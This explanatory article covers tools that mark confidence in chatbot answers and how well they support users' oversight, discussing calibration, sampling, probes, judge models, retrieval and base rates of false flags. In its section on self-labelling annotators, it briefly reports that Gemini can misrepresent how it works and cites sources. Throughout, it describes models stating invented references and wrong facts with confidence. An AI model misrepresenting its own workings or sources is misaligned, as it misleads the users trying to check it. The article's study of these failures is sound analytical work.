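# Tools that annotate confidence in AI answers, and whether they help users oversee AI

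## What are confidence annotators, and what are they meant to oversee?

Confidence annotators are tools that mark how much a reader should rely on different parts of an AI system's answer. Most run in a web browser and, as a chatbot's reply appears, colour phrases, attach a score or put a warning beside a reference. People build them because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes produce false statements ("hallucinations") in the same fluent prose as true ones. Users have asked for similar features. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), one participant in five suggested that language models should cite sources consistently, and several wanted a score showing how confident the system was in its result.

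Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State. The chatbot replies that the bridge opened in July 1938, that it collapsed in a 40-mile-an-hour wind on 7 November 1940, and that a 1952 paper by Hallworth and Preece explains the failure. The collapse date is right, but the bridge opened in July 1940 (construction began in 1938), and the paper does not exist. The chatbot states everything in the same tone and formats the reference as usual, so the user can't tell from the answer which parts are wrong. An annotator that works well would show the opening date in orange and put a warning beside the reference, while leaving the collapse date unmarked, so the user would know which parts to check.

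The chatbot here is the answering model, and the annotator is a separate tool. A claim is a statement that can be true or false by itself, and a flag is a mark on something the user should doubt. Colouring the collapse date, which is correct, would be a false flag, while leaving 1938, which is wrong, unmarked would be a missed error. Some companies add these marks to their own chatbots, which is called built-in annotation.

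*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) provides evidence that readers need this help. The study compared the confidence that language models internally assigned to their answers with the confidence that people had in those answers after reading the models' explanations. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy much better than the readers' did. On multiple-choice questions, readers mainly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. Those models are several generations old, and the size of the gap may have changed since.

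### Calibration, discrimination and reliance

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, so about 80% of the claims that an annotator marks 80% should be true. Discrimination is how well the score separates correct claims from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. Suppose an answering model gets three in four claims right, and an annotator gives every claim a score of 75%. The annotator is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors, because true and false claims get the same score. An annotator that gave 41% to every wrong claim and 42% to every right one would be badly calibrated, but a user who knew to set the cutoff between those two scores could find every error.

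The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.0. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At 0.80, the wrong claim scores higher in one of every five pairs.

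In an example from the same paper, a model that can decline to answer must discard over half of its valid answers to bring its error rate down from 25% to 5%. The same figures can be applied to an annotator checking 100 claims, 25 of which are wrong. For 95% of the unflagged claims to be true, it has to flag about 23 of the errors and at least 38 true claims, so most of its flags would be on true claims.

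Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is what a person does with a system's output, from trust, which is a belief about or attitude to the system. For example, a user may distrust chatbots in general and still copy a date from one into an essay.

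Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Accurate final decisions do not prove appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who merely comply with an accurate system, accepting everything it says, will still perform well. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. An annotator is also an automated aid, so a user can show this bias towards the chatbot, the annotator, or both.

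### What the tools inspect

Current tools fall into four kinds. Some scan the wording of the answer, some try to measure the model's own uncertainty, some look for outside evidence, and some test citations. Several products combine these methods. Each kind would give a different result for the bridge answer.

Wording is the easiest thing to inspect. LLM BS Detector, a Chrome extension from a developer called Building Irrelevance, flags hedges such as "probably", "typically" and "should work" in yellow. It flags expressions of certainty, such as "definitely" and "guaranteed", in red, along with "according to the docs" when there is no link. On the Chrome Web Store's page for *LLM BS Detector*, the developer states that the extension "cannot tell you if a specific fact is wrong" and flags only phrasing that, in the developer's account, goes together with unverified answers. The bridge answer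 contains none of these phrases, so the extension would flag neither of its two errors. Users can also press a button to send the message to a second AI model for a verdict, if they supply an API key (a credential that lets software call the model).

Penalising hedges is also odd, because a chatbot that writes "probably 1938" has fairly warned its reader that the date is uncertain. A scanner that flags "probably" may lead readers to prefer the same answer without it.

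Other developers of wording scanners promise more. *Nudge Lens* looks for language patterns that suggest flattery, overconfidence and vagueness, but its makers advertise it on the Chrome Web Store with the slogan "Stop guessing. Start knowing." Everything Threads' *LiveScope* scores every chatbot reply and highlights the patterns behind the score, including "fabricated specifics", which are hard to detect from wording alone. Users can report false flags and missed errors. Cormac makes more modest claims for *Hmmm*, a Firefox add-on that underlines statistics and comparisons on web pages and attaches one sceptical question to each, and states that it is not a fact checker.

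owenkleinmaier's *Glassbox* straddles a border. In its free mode the extension scans the text locally for hedges, weasel words and similar signs. In its full mode it sends the text to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which judges how far to trust the response and extracts the factual claims. Each claim then carries a confidence rating and a link for verification. So the free mode gives the user evidence about style, while the full mode gives a second model's opinion of the content, and only the full mode has any chance of catching 1938.

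Measuring a model's uncertainty takes more work. A tool can use token probability, the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment it produced, but a browser extension can also estimate uncertainty from the model's answers alone. HalluDetector, listed in the store as *Hallucination detector for ChatGPT*, puts suspicious queries to the model again and flags answers that vary a great deal between runs. Its developers took the method from a paper called SelfCheckGPT and stress that it needs no database of facts. If the reruns gave the bridge's opening as 1938, 1940 and 1939, the variation would expose the problem, but the method would miss the error if the model repeated 1938 each time. The extension also scans wording, and its list of suspicious patterns includes specific dates "without verification". That rule would presumably flag the true collapse date along with the false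 opening date.

Kunkun's *AI Credibility Visualizer* has the answering model label the evidence for its own claims. The user copies a prompt into the chatbot's custom instructions, the model writes short evidence codes next to its claims, and the extension turns the codes into colours, with green for "Verified", orange for "Caution" and red for "Alert". Kunkun presents this as a way to see whether the AI searched for something, recalled it from training or made it up. But the extension makes no outside calls, so it has not verified the claims it marks green. A chatbot with web access may have looked a claim up, but the colour reflects only what the model wrote about it. In the bridge example, the model that invented Hallworth and Preece would also grade the reference. One reason for caution is that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources, as Google warns in *Learn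 about responses from Gemini Apps*.

SumatoSoft's *NoParrot.ai* sends the question to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It splits an answer into claims and colours each one green if all four models agree, yellow if the claim looks doubtful and red if the models contradict each other. It also adds a single score from 0 to 100. Agreement is some evidence that a claim is correct, but models that learned from the same web pages can share a mistake, which the tool will then mark green.

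Annotators that use outside evidence avoid some of that trouble because they consult documents. LLM Cross-Checker combines the opinions of five other models with live results from Brave Search, a web search engine. According to its Chrome Web Store page, it gives the user a verdict of "High Confidence", "Caution" or "High Risk". Any decent web page on the bridge would show that 1938 is wrong. A search is less useful for a claim that few people have written about.

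Citation checkers test whether a cited work exists (an existence check) or whether it says what the answer cites it for (a support check). Kust's *pinock.io*, an extension for ChatGPT, attempts both. It looks for broken links, possibly fabricated references and citations that may not support the claim beside them, and picks out statistics and factual claims that need verification. An existence check should catch the Hallworth and Preece citation, but it can't test the opening date, because the chatbot gave no source for it. Kust warns that the findings of automated checks can be incomplete or incorrect, and tells users to consult a qualified person and primary sources for important medical, legal and financial decisions.

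### Google's double-check feature

Google built a feature into Gemini itself that compared responses with outside evidence. When a user clicked "Double-check response" under a response, Google Search looked for content similar to, or different from, the statements in it. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a page of design guidance, presents the feature as an example of expressing uncertainty visually. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with their actual users.

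The colours need careful reading. In its older help text, Google defined them as follows:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
| Orange | Google Search found content that is likely different, or found no relevant content |
| No highlight | There is too little information to evaluate the statement, or the statement does not aim to convey a fact |

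Orange therefore covers two situations that call for different responses. The claim that the bridge opened in 1938 would be orange because other pages contradict it. A true but obscure claim, such as the name of a riveter who worked on the towers, could also be orange because no page mentions it. A user who takes orange to mean "wrong" will reject both claims. The text included an instruction to click a highlighted statement to see what the search had found, and clicking was the only way to tell the two situations apart. A green claim can also be wrong, because similar content elsewhere on the web may repeat the same error. The link beside a highlight was not necessarily the source Gemini had used for its answer. The feature skipped code and tables.

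Google seems to have withdrawn the colours during 2026. In late May it still listed a help article on viewing related sources and double-checking responses. By late November it listed only *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, under a heading that still begins with "Double-check". That article describes a Sources button that opens a side panel of links, and it doesn't mention highlights. Some responses have no button because Gemini provided no links for them.

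The change moves work back to the user, who used to see a rough verdict on each statement in the colours and now has to open the linked pages and make the comparison. Budaraju (2026), in *More ways to connect with the web from Search*, also announced clearer links and more context about sources for AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google Search.

### Oversight from the user's side

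All these tools serve user-side oversight, in which the person who receives AI output checks it. Developers, evaluators and regulators also oversee AI systems, through tests before release, benchmarks, incident reports and legal duties, but they are not normally present when a reader receives a particular answer. The reader knows why they asked and what depends on the answer. They may have a contract, a laboratory result or a family letter that the model never had, and they can decide not to act on the answer. A pupil doing homework and an engineer preparing court testimony might get the same paragraph about the bridge, and only they know how much a wrong date would matter.

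Some professions already require this checking. In the legal sector, well-publicised misconduct cases over AI tools prompted policies that make users responsible for the accuracy of generated answers, and Irons and colleagues report similar practices in research and healthcare. For high-risk systems, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to provide the system in a form that helps the people assigned to oversee it understand its capacities and limitations. It must also help them stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, termed automation bias in the law. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a bridge has no such assigned role and usually no training for it.

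The user also has limited information. They cannot tell whether the wrong date is a one-off error or one that thousands of other people are getting. They cannot see the training data or most of the company's test results, and ordinary chat windows do not display token probabilities. Asking the chatbot to explain itself helps little, since its account of how it works can also be false. An annotator can give the user a little more information by rerunning the question to see whether the answer varies, or by searching for a document. Neither method reveals a pattern across many users, which a developer with access to logs is better placed to find.

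### From a score to a better decision

For an annotator to help, its score must be informative, and the user must notice the score, read it correctly, and then check the claim. That check must also lead to a better decision.

Confidence scores are easy to misread. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American users of AI tools. All of them thought it would be useful to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that would mean. Some took a percentage as the probability that the response was correct. Others took it as the proportion of the response that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the response, so the user didn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview. If an annotator put 70%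 on the whole bridge answer, a user with the first interpretation would doubt all of it equally, while a user with the second would look for the inaccurate 30%. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is.

The interviewees described a sensible use for the marks, as a guide to how much checking to do, or in one participant's words, "how much research I should put in myself". But users may not be in the habit of relying on confidence information this way. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States, most said they verify responses at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere and inspecting sources, and less by consulting confidence information from the AI.

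Checking also doesn't always lead to a better decision. Irons and colleagues asked people to judge AI-extracted facts about conservation articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Participants who had an AI-written explanation worked faster than those who had only the full article, but they accepted more answers and caught fewer errors.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose an annotator flags 70% of wrong claims, and users notice 80% of the flags, interpret 75% of those correctly, check half of them, and correct the claim in 90% of the checks. Out of 100 wrong claims, users would correct about 19. An annotator that flagged every error would raise that to 27. With the original annotator, persuading users to check every flag they had noticed and understood would raise it to 38. These figures are invented, and real ones vary with the tool and the task, but better error detection is not always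 the improvement that helps most.

Some users will skip the check and discard whatever is orange. That removes 1938, but it also removes true statements that were wrongly flagged, replacing overreliance with underreliance. Others will treat every unflagged claim as verified. A missed error can then do them more harm than it would have without an annotator, because they might otherwise have looked it up.

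## Where does the confidence score come from, and how often is it right?

These tools get their confidence scores in seven main ways. A tool can read the probabilities that the answering model gave to its words, ask the model how confident it is, compare several answers to the same question, scan for hedging phrases, read the model's internal activations, have a second model judge the answer, or look for evidence elsewhere. The method determines which errors the tool can find. It also determines whether the tool can work as a browser extension, because an extension can normally read only the text on the page.

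| Method | What the annotator needs | Is the text on the page enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The numbers the model produced as it wrote the answer | No |
| Stated confidence | A reply from the answering model to a request for a rating | Only if the answer already contains a rating |
| Sampling | The user's question and several new answers to it | No |
| Hedge scanning | A list of phrases | Yes |
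| Probes | The model's weights and internal activations | No |
| Second model as judge | Access to another model | Yes, once the tool sends it to that model |
| Retrieved evidence | A search engine or document collection, and a model to compare texts | Yes, once the tool runs the search |

### Token probabilities and who still provides them

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token. Programs usually report the natural logarithm of the chosen token's probability, which is 0 when the probability is 1 and more negative for less likely tokens.

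An annotator that colours whole words has to combine the probabilities of their fragments. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) averages the log probabilities of a word's fragments and defines the word's uncertainty as 1 − exp(average). If a word has three fragments with log probabilities of −0.1, −0.7 and −0.4, the average is −0.4 and 1 − exp(−0.4) = 0.33, so the tool would show the word as 33% uncertain. Multiplying the three probabilities (about 0.90, 0.50 and 0.67) would instead give 0.30, or 70% uncertainty. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful merely because they have more fragments, but it also partly hides the uncertainty of the middle fragment, which had a probability of only about 0.50.

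A more serious problem is that the number measures how likely the wording was, given the text before it, and one fact can be worded in many ways. In the bridge answer from the previous section, "opened" might get a low probability because "was completed" would also have fit, while the wrong year, 1938, gets a high one. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as confusing variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning. It adds that an answer's length biases the score for the whole answer.

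In *A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses*, Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 four kinds of question: the length of a well-documented car, the cargo space of a fictional one, the cargo space of a real SUV without saying whether the rear seats were up, and a delivery time that naturally varies. The probability of the chosen token showed limited promise, because correct answers sometimes had low probabilities and wrong answers sometimes had high ones. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens were more useful. They formed a sharp peak for the documented car, a low, flat spread for the fictional one, and often two peaks for the ambiguous question. At the time, OpenAI's interface provided these five probabilities for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

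The leading commercial models now offer even less access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which turns off reasoning before the answer. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting. OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as offering it, so developers should still be able to get probabilities from these models by turning reasoning off.

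Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves their field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer, J_Kvt, asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. The reply was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. DeepInfra, a hosting company, returns the log probability of each token for such models, with up to 20 alternatives at each position.

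A browser extension gains little even from an API that returns probabilities, because they are for the answer the API has just generated, not the one the user is reading in the chat window. Also, a model that settles on 1938 while reasoning will probably give 1938 a high probability in its final answer, even if the reasoning was poor.

### Asking the model for a number

The simplest substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three ways to do this. In the plainest, called verbalized confidence, the model writes an answer and a score together, but it may consider only the answer it already prefers. A second prompt asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. The strictest asks for probabilities over several candidates, including "None of the above", that must add up to 1. If 1938 and 1940 are both candidates, any probability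 given to 1938 reduces what is left for 1940.

An annotator can ask any chatbot it can reach to state its confidence, which makes this method attractive for closed models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how good the stated numbers are by putting 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of single words from well-known books.

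The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so confident mistakes worsen the average a lot. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time will average 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 with standard reasoning and 0.141 with low reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models.

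A Brier score reflects both accuracy and the quality of the confidence ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its confidence would have matched its overall accuracy but would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and it would have scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 was better, so its confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer got only 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, so the volunteer was considerably better at knowing which answers were guesses.

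Two other measures assess calibration directly. The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. However, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half its answers and gets 70% of those right, and states 60% on the other half and gets 80% of those right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, although every stated figure is off by 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this cancellation by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the size of the error across the bins, which gives 0.20 here. The result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses.

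Stated confidence is more accurate on multiple-choice questions than on most chatbot answers, because the model can see the alternatives. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the other extreme in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then estimated its chance on each and attempted the 87 that survived an audit. The estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, where guessing would give 0.5. The model therefore predicted its own success fairly well for research mathematics, but a tool that flagged claims with scores of that quality would still make many mistakes.

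### Comparing several answers

HalluDetector's extension uses sampling, a method taken from SelfCheckGPT. It runs the same question through the model repeatedly and checks whether the answers agree, rather than asking the model to rate its own answer. The method requires some randomness in the model's word choice, but it doesn't need token probabilities.

Semantic entropy is a more formal version. The survey of uncertainty methods explains the steps:

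1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that have the same meaning. Two answers go into one group if a language-inference model judges that each entails the other, so "it opened in 1938" and "1938 was the opening year" count as one.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

Suppose ten sampled answers give the bridge's opening year as 1938 seven times, 1940 twice and 1939 once. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten different years would give 2.30. A tool with a cutoff of, say, 0.5 would flag the date, and the user would have reason to look it up. If all ten answers gave the same year, the entropy would be 0, even if that year was wrong. The method measures how much the answers vary, so it cannot distinguish a consistently correct answer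 from a consistent mistake.

Entropy is also calculated for the question as a whole, so in the mixed example, a user whose chatbot had correctly written 1940 would see the same 0.80. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) provides a more useful formula for scoring individual sentences. Liu and Cohan sample further answers, have a judge model count how many contradict a given sentence, and subtract that share from 1. With the same ten samples, a sentence giving 1938 would get a confidence of 0.7 and a sentence giving 1940 would get 0.2, so in this case the score would steer the reader towards the wrong date.

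The main drawback of sampling several answers is the extra computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, reports that semantic entropy takes six times as much computation as a single answer when it uses five samples, and eleven times as much when it uses ten. Companies also limit how developers can sample. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models do not let developers raise the randomness above its default, so an annotation tool gets only the variation the default provides. The extension may also reach the model without the web search, earlier messages or personal settings that shaped the answer in the chat window.

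The extra calls usually improve error detection. In the image study, stated confidence was close to guessing, with several AUROC values around 0.58, while the best sampling method reached 0.82 in one comparison. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports 0.88 for its own refinement of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, against 0.65 for the entropy of token probabilities. Developers of a new method tend to test it where it does well, so 0.88 is probably nearer the top of the range than the middle.

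A method can be good at separating right answers from wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares methods on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model. On one benchmark, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.60 for stated probability, but its calibration error was 0.45. A tool could use those scores to rank claims but should not display them as percentages. On another benchmark, semantic entropy was only slightly better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.54, and stated probability was slightly worse than guessing, at 0.47, although it had the lower calibration error. We can infer little about GPT-6 or Claude from a model this small, but the results show how much a method's ranking can depend on the questions and the measure.

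### Whether hedging words mean anything

A hedge scanner needs no model calls, so it would be an efficient way to estimate confidence if phrases like "probably" and "I think" tracked the answering model's internal confidence. Liu and Cohan tested this in 13 models on 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when it was uncertain, measured its confidence in each sentence by the contradiction count described above, and averaged that confidence for each hedge. The test is lenient because it lets each model use hedges in its own way. If a model used "perhaps" only when it was 90% sure, the word would still be informative to anyone who knew that habit.

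GPT-5's confidence when it used a given hedge varied between types of task. Within one type of task, its confidence in a sentence was on average 0.11 away from the usual value for the hedge it had used. When the researchers took the usual value from a different task, the error rose to 0.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were closer together, at 0.08 and 0.12, but mainly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence. The averages for its different hedges varied by only about 8% of their mean, so a reader would have learned almost nothing about its confidence from whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly".

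Most of the useful information came from whether a sentence had a hedge at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash's hedges ranked in much the same order from task to task, with a correlation of 0.86, when the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation fell to 0.39. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A scanner that marks every hedged sentence in one colour may therefore be picking up a real signal, but if it also rates "probably" as safer than "perhaps", that distinction is mostly unfounded.

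These results concern the model's confidence, not whether what it wrote is true. A scanner depends on both the hedges matching the model's confidence and that confidence matching the facts.

### Errors made with high certainty

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the mistakes that models repeat with confidence from their other mistakes. They asked two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a harder set of short questions. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again with different wording, instructions and amounts of randomness, without adding any information. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as a semantic illusion, or recoverable error. If every version failed and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as a confabulation,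 or persistent error. A separate group held the questions that the model never got right but sometimes answered by admitting uncertainty.

When no instruction allowed the model to say "I don't know", 36% of the wrong answers were persistent errors and 62% were recoverable. When one of the instructions did allow it, persistent errors fell to 4% and admissions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Much of the model's apparent confidence therefore came from instructions that didn't include that option.

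Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, seven of which rely on uncertainty. When the model was not invited to admit ignorance, those seven missed 34% of persistent errors on average, about the same share as for recoverable errors. They still caught most persistent errors, probably because a model can be wrong in a different way each time, which raises the entropy. When the model was invited to admit ignorance, few persistent errors remained, and the methods missed 50% of them. Results varied widely between methods in both cases, so neither figure can be used to predict how a particular tool would do.

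The methods were best at identifying answers in which the model had expressed uncertainty, where readers need the least help. A developer who counts these answers as detected hallucinations can report a high success rate for a tool that mostly repeats warnings already in the text.

Recoverable errors are still the more common problem. With the invitation in place, they made up 64% of wrong answers, and the uncertainty methods missed about 36% of them. Out of every 100 wrong answers, roughly 23 recoverable errors and two persistent ones therefore went unflagged. For the median question in the recoverable group, Gemma gave the right answer on only about one in six of 30 rephrasings, and Llama on about one in eight, so a user who asked again once or twice would usually get the same kind of wrong answer.

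A model can be confidently wrong on a question it is able to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first found questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then looked for prompts with the same meaning that led it to a wrong answer. Across three open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. The high-certainty errors were also more consistent across prompts than other errors, so they are hard to catch with a sampling method.

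*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) gives a plausible account of when uncertainty helps detect errors. Errors caused by too little knowledge, excessive randomness or straying from the source during writing tend to produce signs of uncertainty, but errors caused by wrong stored knowledge usually do not. If the answering model learned from many pages that confused the start of the bridge's construction with its opening, it would probably give 1938 as the opening year with little sign of uncertainty. The paper recommends combining uncertainty with retrieval, so that answers can be checked against sources outside the model.

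All of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones behind today's leading chatbots. The frequencies will differ in those larger models, but the mechanism does not depend on size, because any model that has strongly learned a wrong fact can repeat it with high confidence.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers use probes to look for evidence of errors that is present inside the model but not in its text. As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers collect activations from answers they know are right or wrong and train a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, to tell the two groups apart. The trained probe then scores each new answer with almost no extra computation.

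Methods based on a model's internal states show promise for catching the errors that sampling misses. Kim and colleagues found that these were the best of the uncertainty methods at detecting persistent errors, while methods that rely on the model's stated uncertainty were the worst. Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically on errors made with high certainty, and these outperformed general-purpose methods by 1% to 5%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a model's activations can hold traces of the right answer even when the model confidently gives a wrong one.

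Probes read a model's activations, which a browser extension cannot access in a commercial chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot can use probes for built-in annotation, as can organisations that run open-weight models themselves. An independent tool for a commercial chatbot has to use evidence from outside the answering model.

### Judges and retrieved evidence

The easiest outside check is to have a second model read the answer and rate its claims, as Glassbox's full mode does. This takes one model call and works on any text. Suppose an answer gives 1938 as the year a bridge opened, when the correct year is 1940. If the second model has the correct date, it will catch the error even when the answering model would repeat it consistently, but the second model may also make the same mistake.

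Developers give judge models two kinds of job. One is to decide whether a claim is true. This depends on the judge's knowledge, and the resulting score is the judge's own stated confidence, with all the problems described above. The other is to compare two supplied pieces of text. Current models are good at this sort of reading task. Liu and Cohan used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, to pick out hedges. They checked 300 examples by hand and found that it had missed none and that 97% of its picks were correct. That figure is only a rough guide, because picking out hedges is easier than judging whether two paragraphs conflict.

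Evidence checkers rely on the reading job. A typical one works in four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims. The tool needs this step because errors in long answers are scattered over many small facts, as Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, point out from earlier benchmarks.
2. The tool turns each claim into a search query and retrieves passages.
3. A model compares the claim with each passage and decides whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
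4. The tool combines these verdicts into a mark.

Each step can fail. If the tool splits the answer badly, it may search for "it opened in 1938" without specifying what "it" is. The search may return pages about the second Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in 1950, instead of the first. The comparison may treat a source that doesn't mention the claim as contradicting it. Checking a reference also requires matching the citation to a catalogue record, which can fail too.

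This search has the advantage of not depending on how confident the answering model was. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, methods that used external knowledge detected recoverable errors, persistent errors and admissions of uncertainty at similar rates. They were also the only methods that corrected a meaningful share of the persistent errors they detected, though even with outside material that share was only about 20%. The other methods corrected almost none. Kim and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the outside material contains the missing fact. An annotator only has to raise a doubt, which is easier than supplying the correction, but it also depends on finding the right page.

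### How many flags are true

Suppose an annotator flags 80% of wrong claims and leaves 80% of correct claims unflagged. The share of its flags that fall on wrong claims depends on how often the answering model errs, so it isn't necessarily 80%.

Let *e* be the share of claims that are wrong. The tool flags 0.8*e* of all claims correctly. It also flags a fifth of the correct ones, which is 0.2(1 − *e*) of the total. The share of flags that are true is therefore 0.8*e* / (0.8*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*)). For 1,000 claims this gives:

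| Claims that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flags that are true | Errors left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% | 40 |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% | 10 |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% | 2 |

The tool is equally good in every row, but errors are rarer in the lower rows. A user who checked every flag would make two checks for each error found in the top row, about six in the middle row and about 26 in the bottom row, a rate few people will keep up for long.

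Published tests can hide this effect because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. *Probability is Not Enough* calculates its AUROC and calibration figures on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. In that setting, 80% of the flags from the tool above would be correct, but only 17% would be correct for a user whose chatbot errs once in 20 claims.

Catching 80% of errors while leaving 80% of correct claims unflagged is also a fairly optimistic assumption. If the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width, this requires an AUROC of about 0.88, which Karimi and colleagues reached on trivia questions. An AUROC of 0.75 is nearer the middle of the range reported for realistic factual questions. A tool with that AUROC could catch 68% of errors while leaving 68% of correct claims unflagged. Its flags would then be correct 35% of the time when 20% of claims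 are wrong, 10% of the time when 5% are wrong, and 2% of the time when 1% are wrong.

A developer can respond by raising the cutoff so that the tool flags only the most suspicious claims. More of the flags will then be right, but the tool will miss more errors. If half the flags must mark real errors, the better tool, with an AUROC of 0.88 and the same bell curves, can catch 80% of the errors when 20% of claims are wrong, but only about 34% when 5% are wrong and about 6% when 1% are. To catch 80% at an error rate of 1%, with half the flags still right, it would have to leave more than 99% of correct claims unflagged.

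As answering models improve, then, an annotator must also improve to keep its flags equally trustworthy. The errors may also become harder to catch. Kim and colleagues argue that as models learn to admit ignorance, the mistakes that remain are mostly confident ones, which are the hardest to detect from signals in the output. If an annotator caught 50% of errors instead of 80%, with the same rate of false flags, only 12% of its flags would be correct when 5% of answers are wrong.

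Flagging makes the unflagged text more reliable. In the bottom row of the table, two of the 794 unflagged claims are wrong. But most of that reliability comes from the answering model, which makes only ten errors in the full 1,000 claims.

Averages across all claims also hide a lot of variation. A chatbot that is wrong once in 100 claims about famous bridges may be wrong once in five about the people who built them. The top row of the table still applies to those claims. An annotator can therefore focus on the kinds of claim that the answering model gets wrong most often, such as exact figures about obscure subjects, and leave the rest unmarked.

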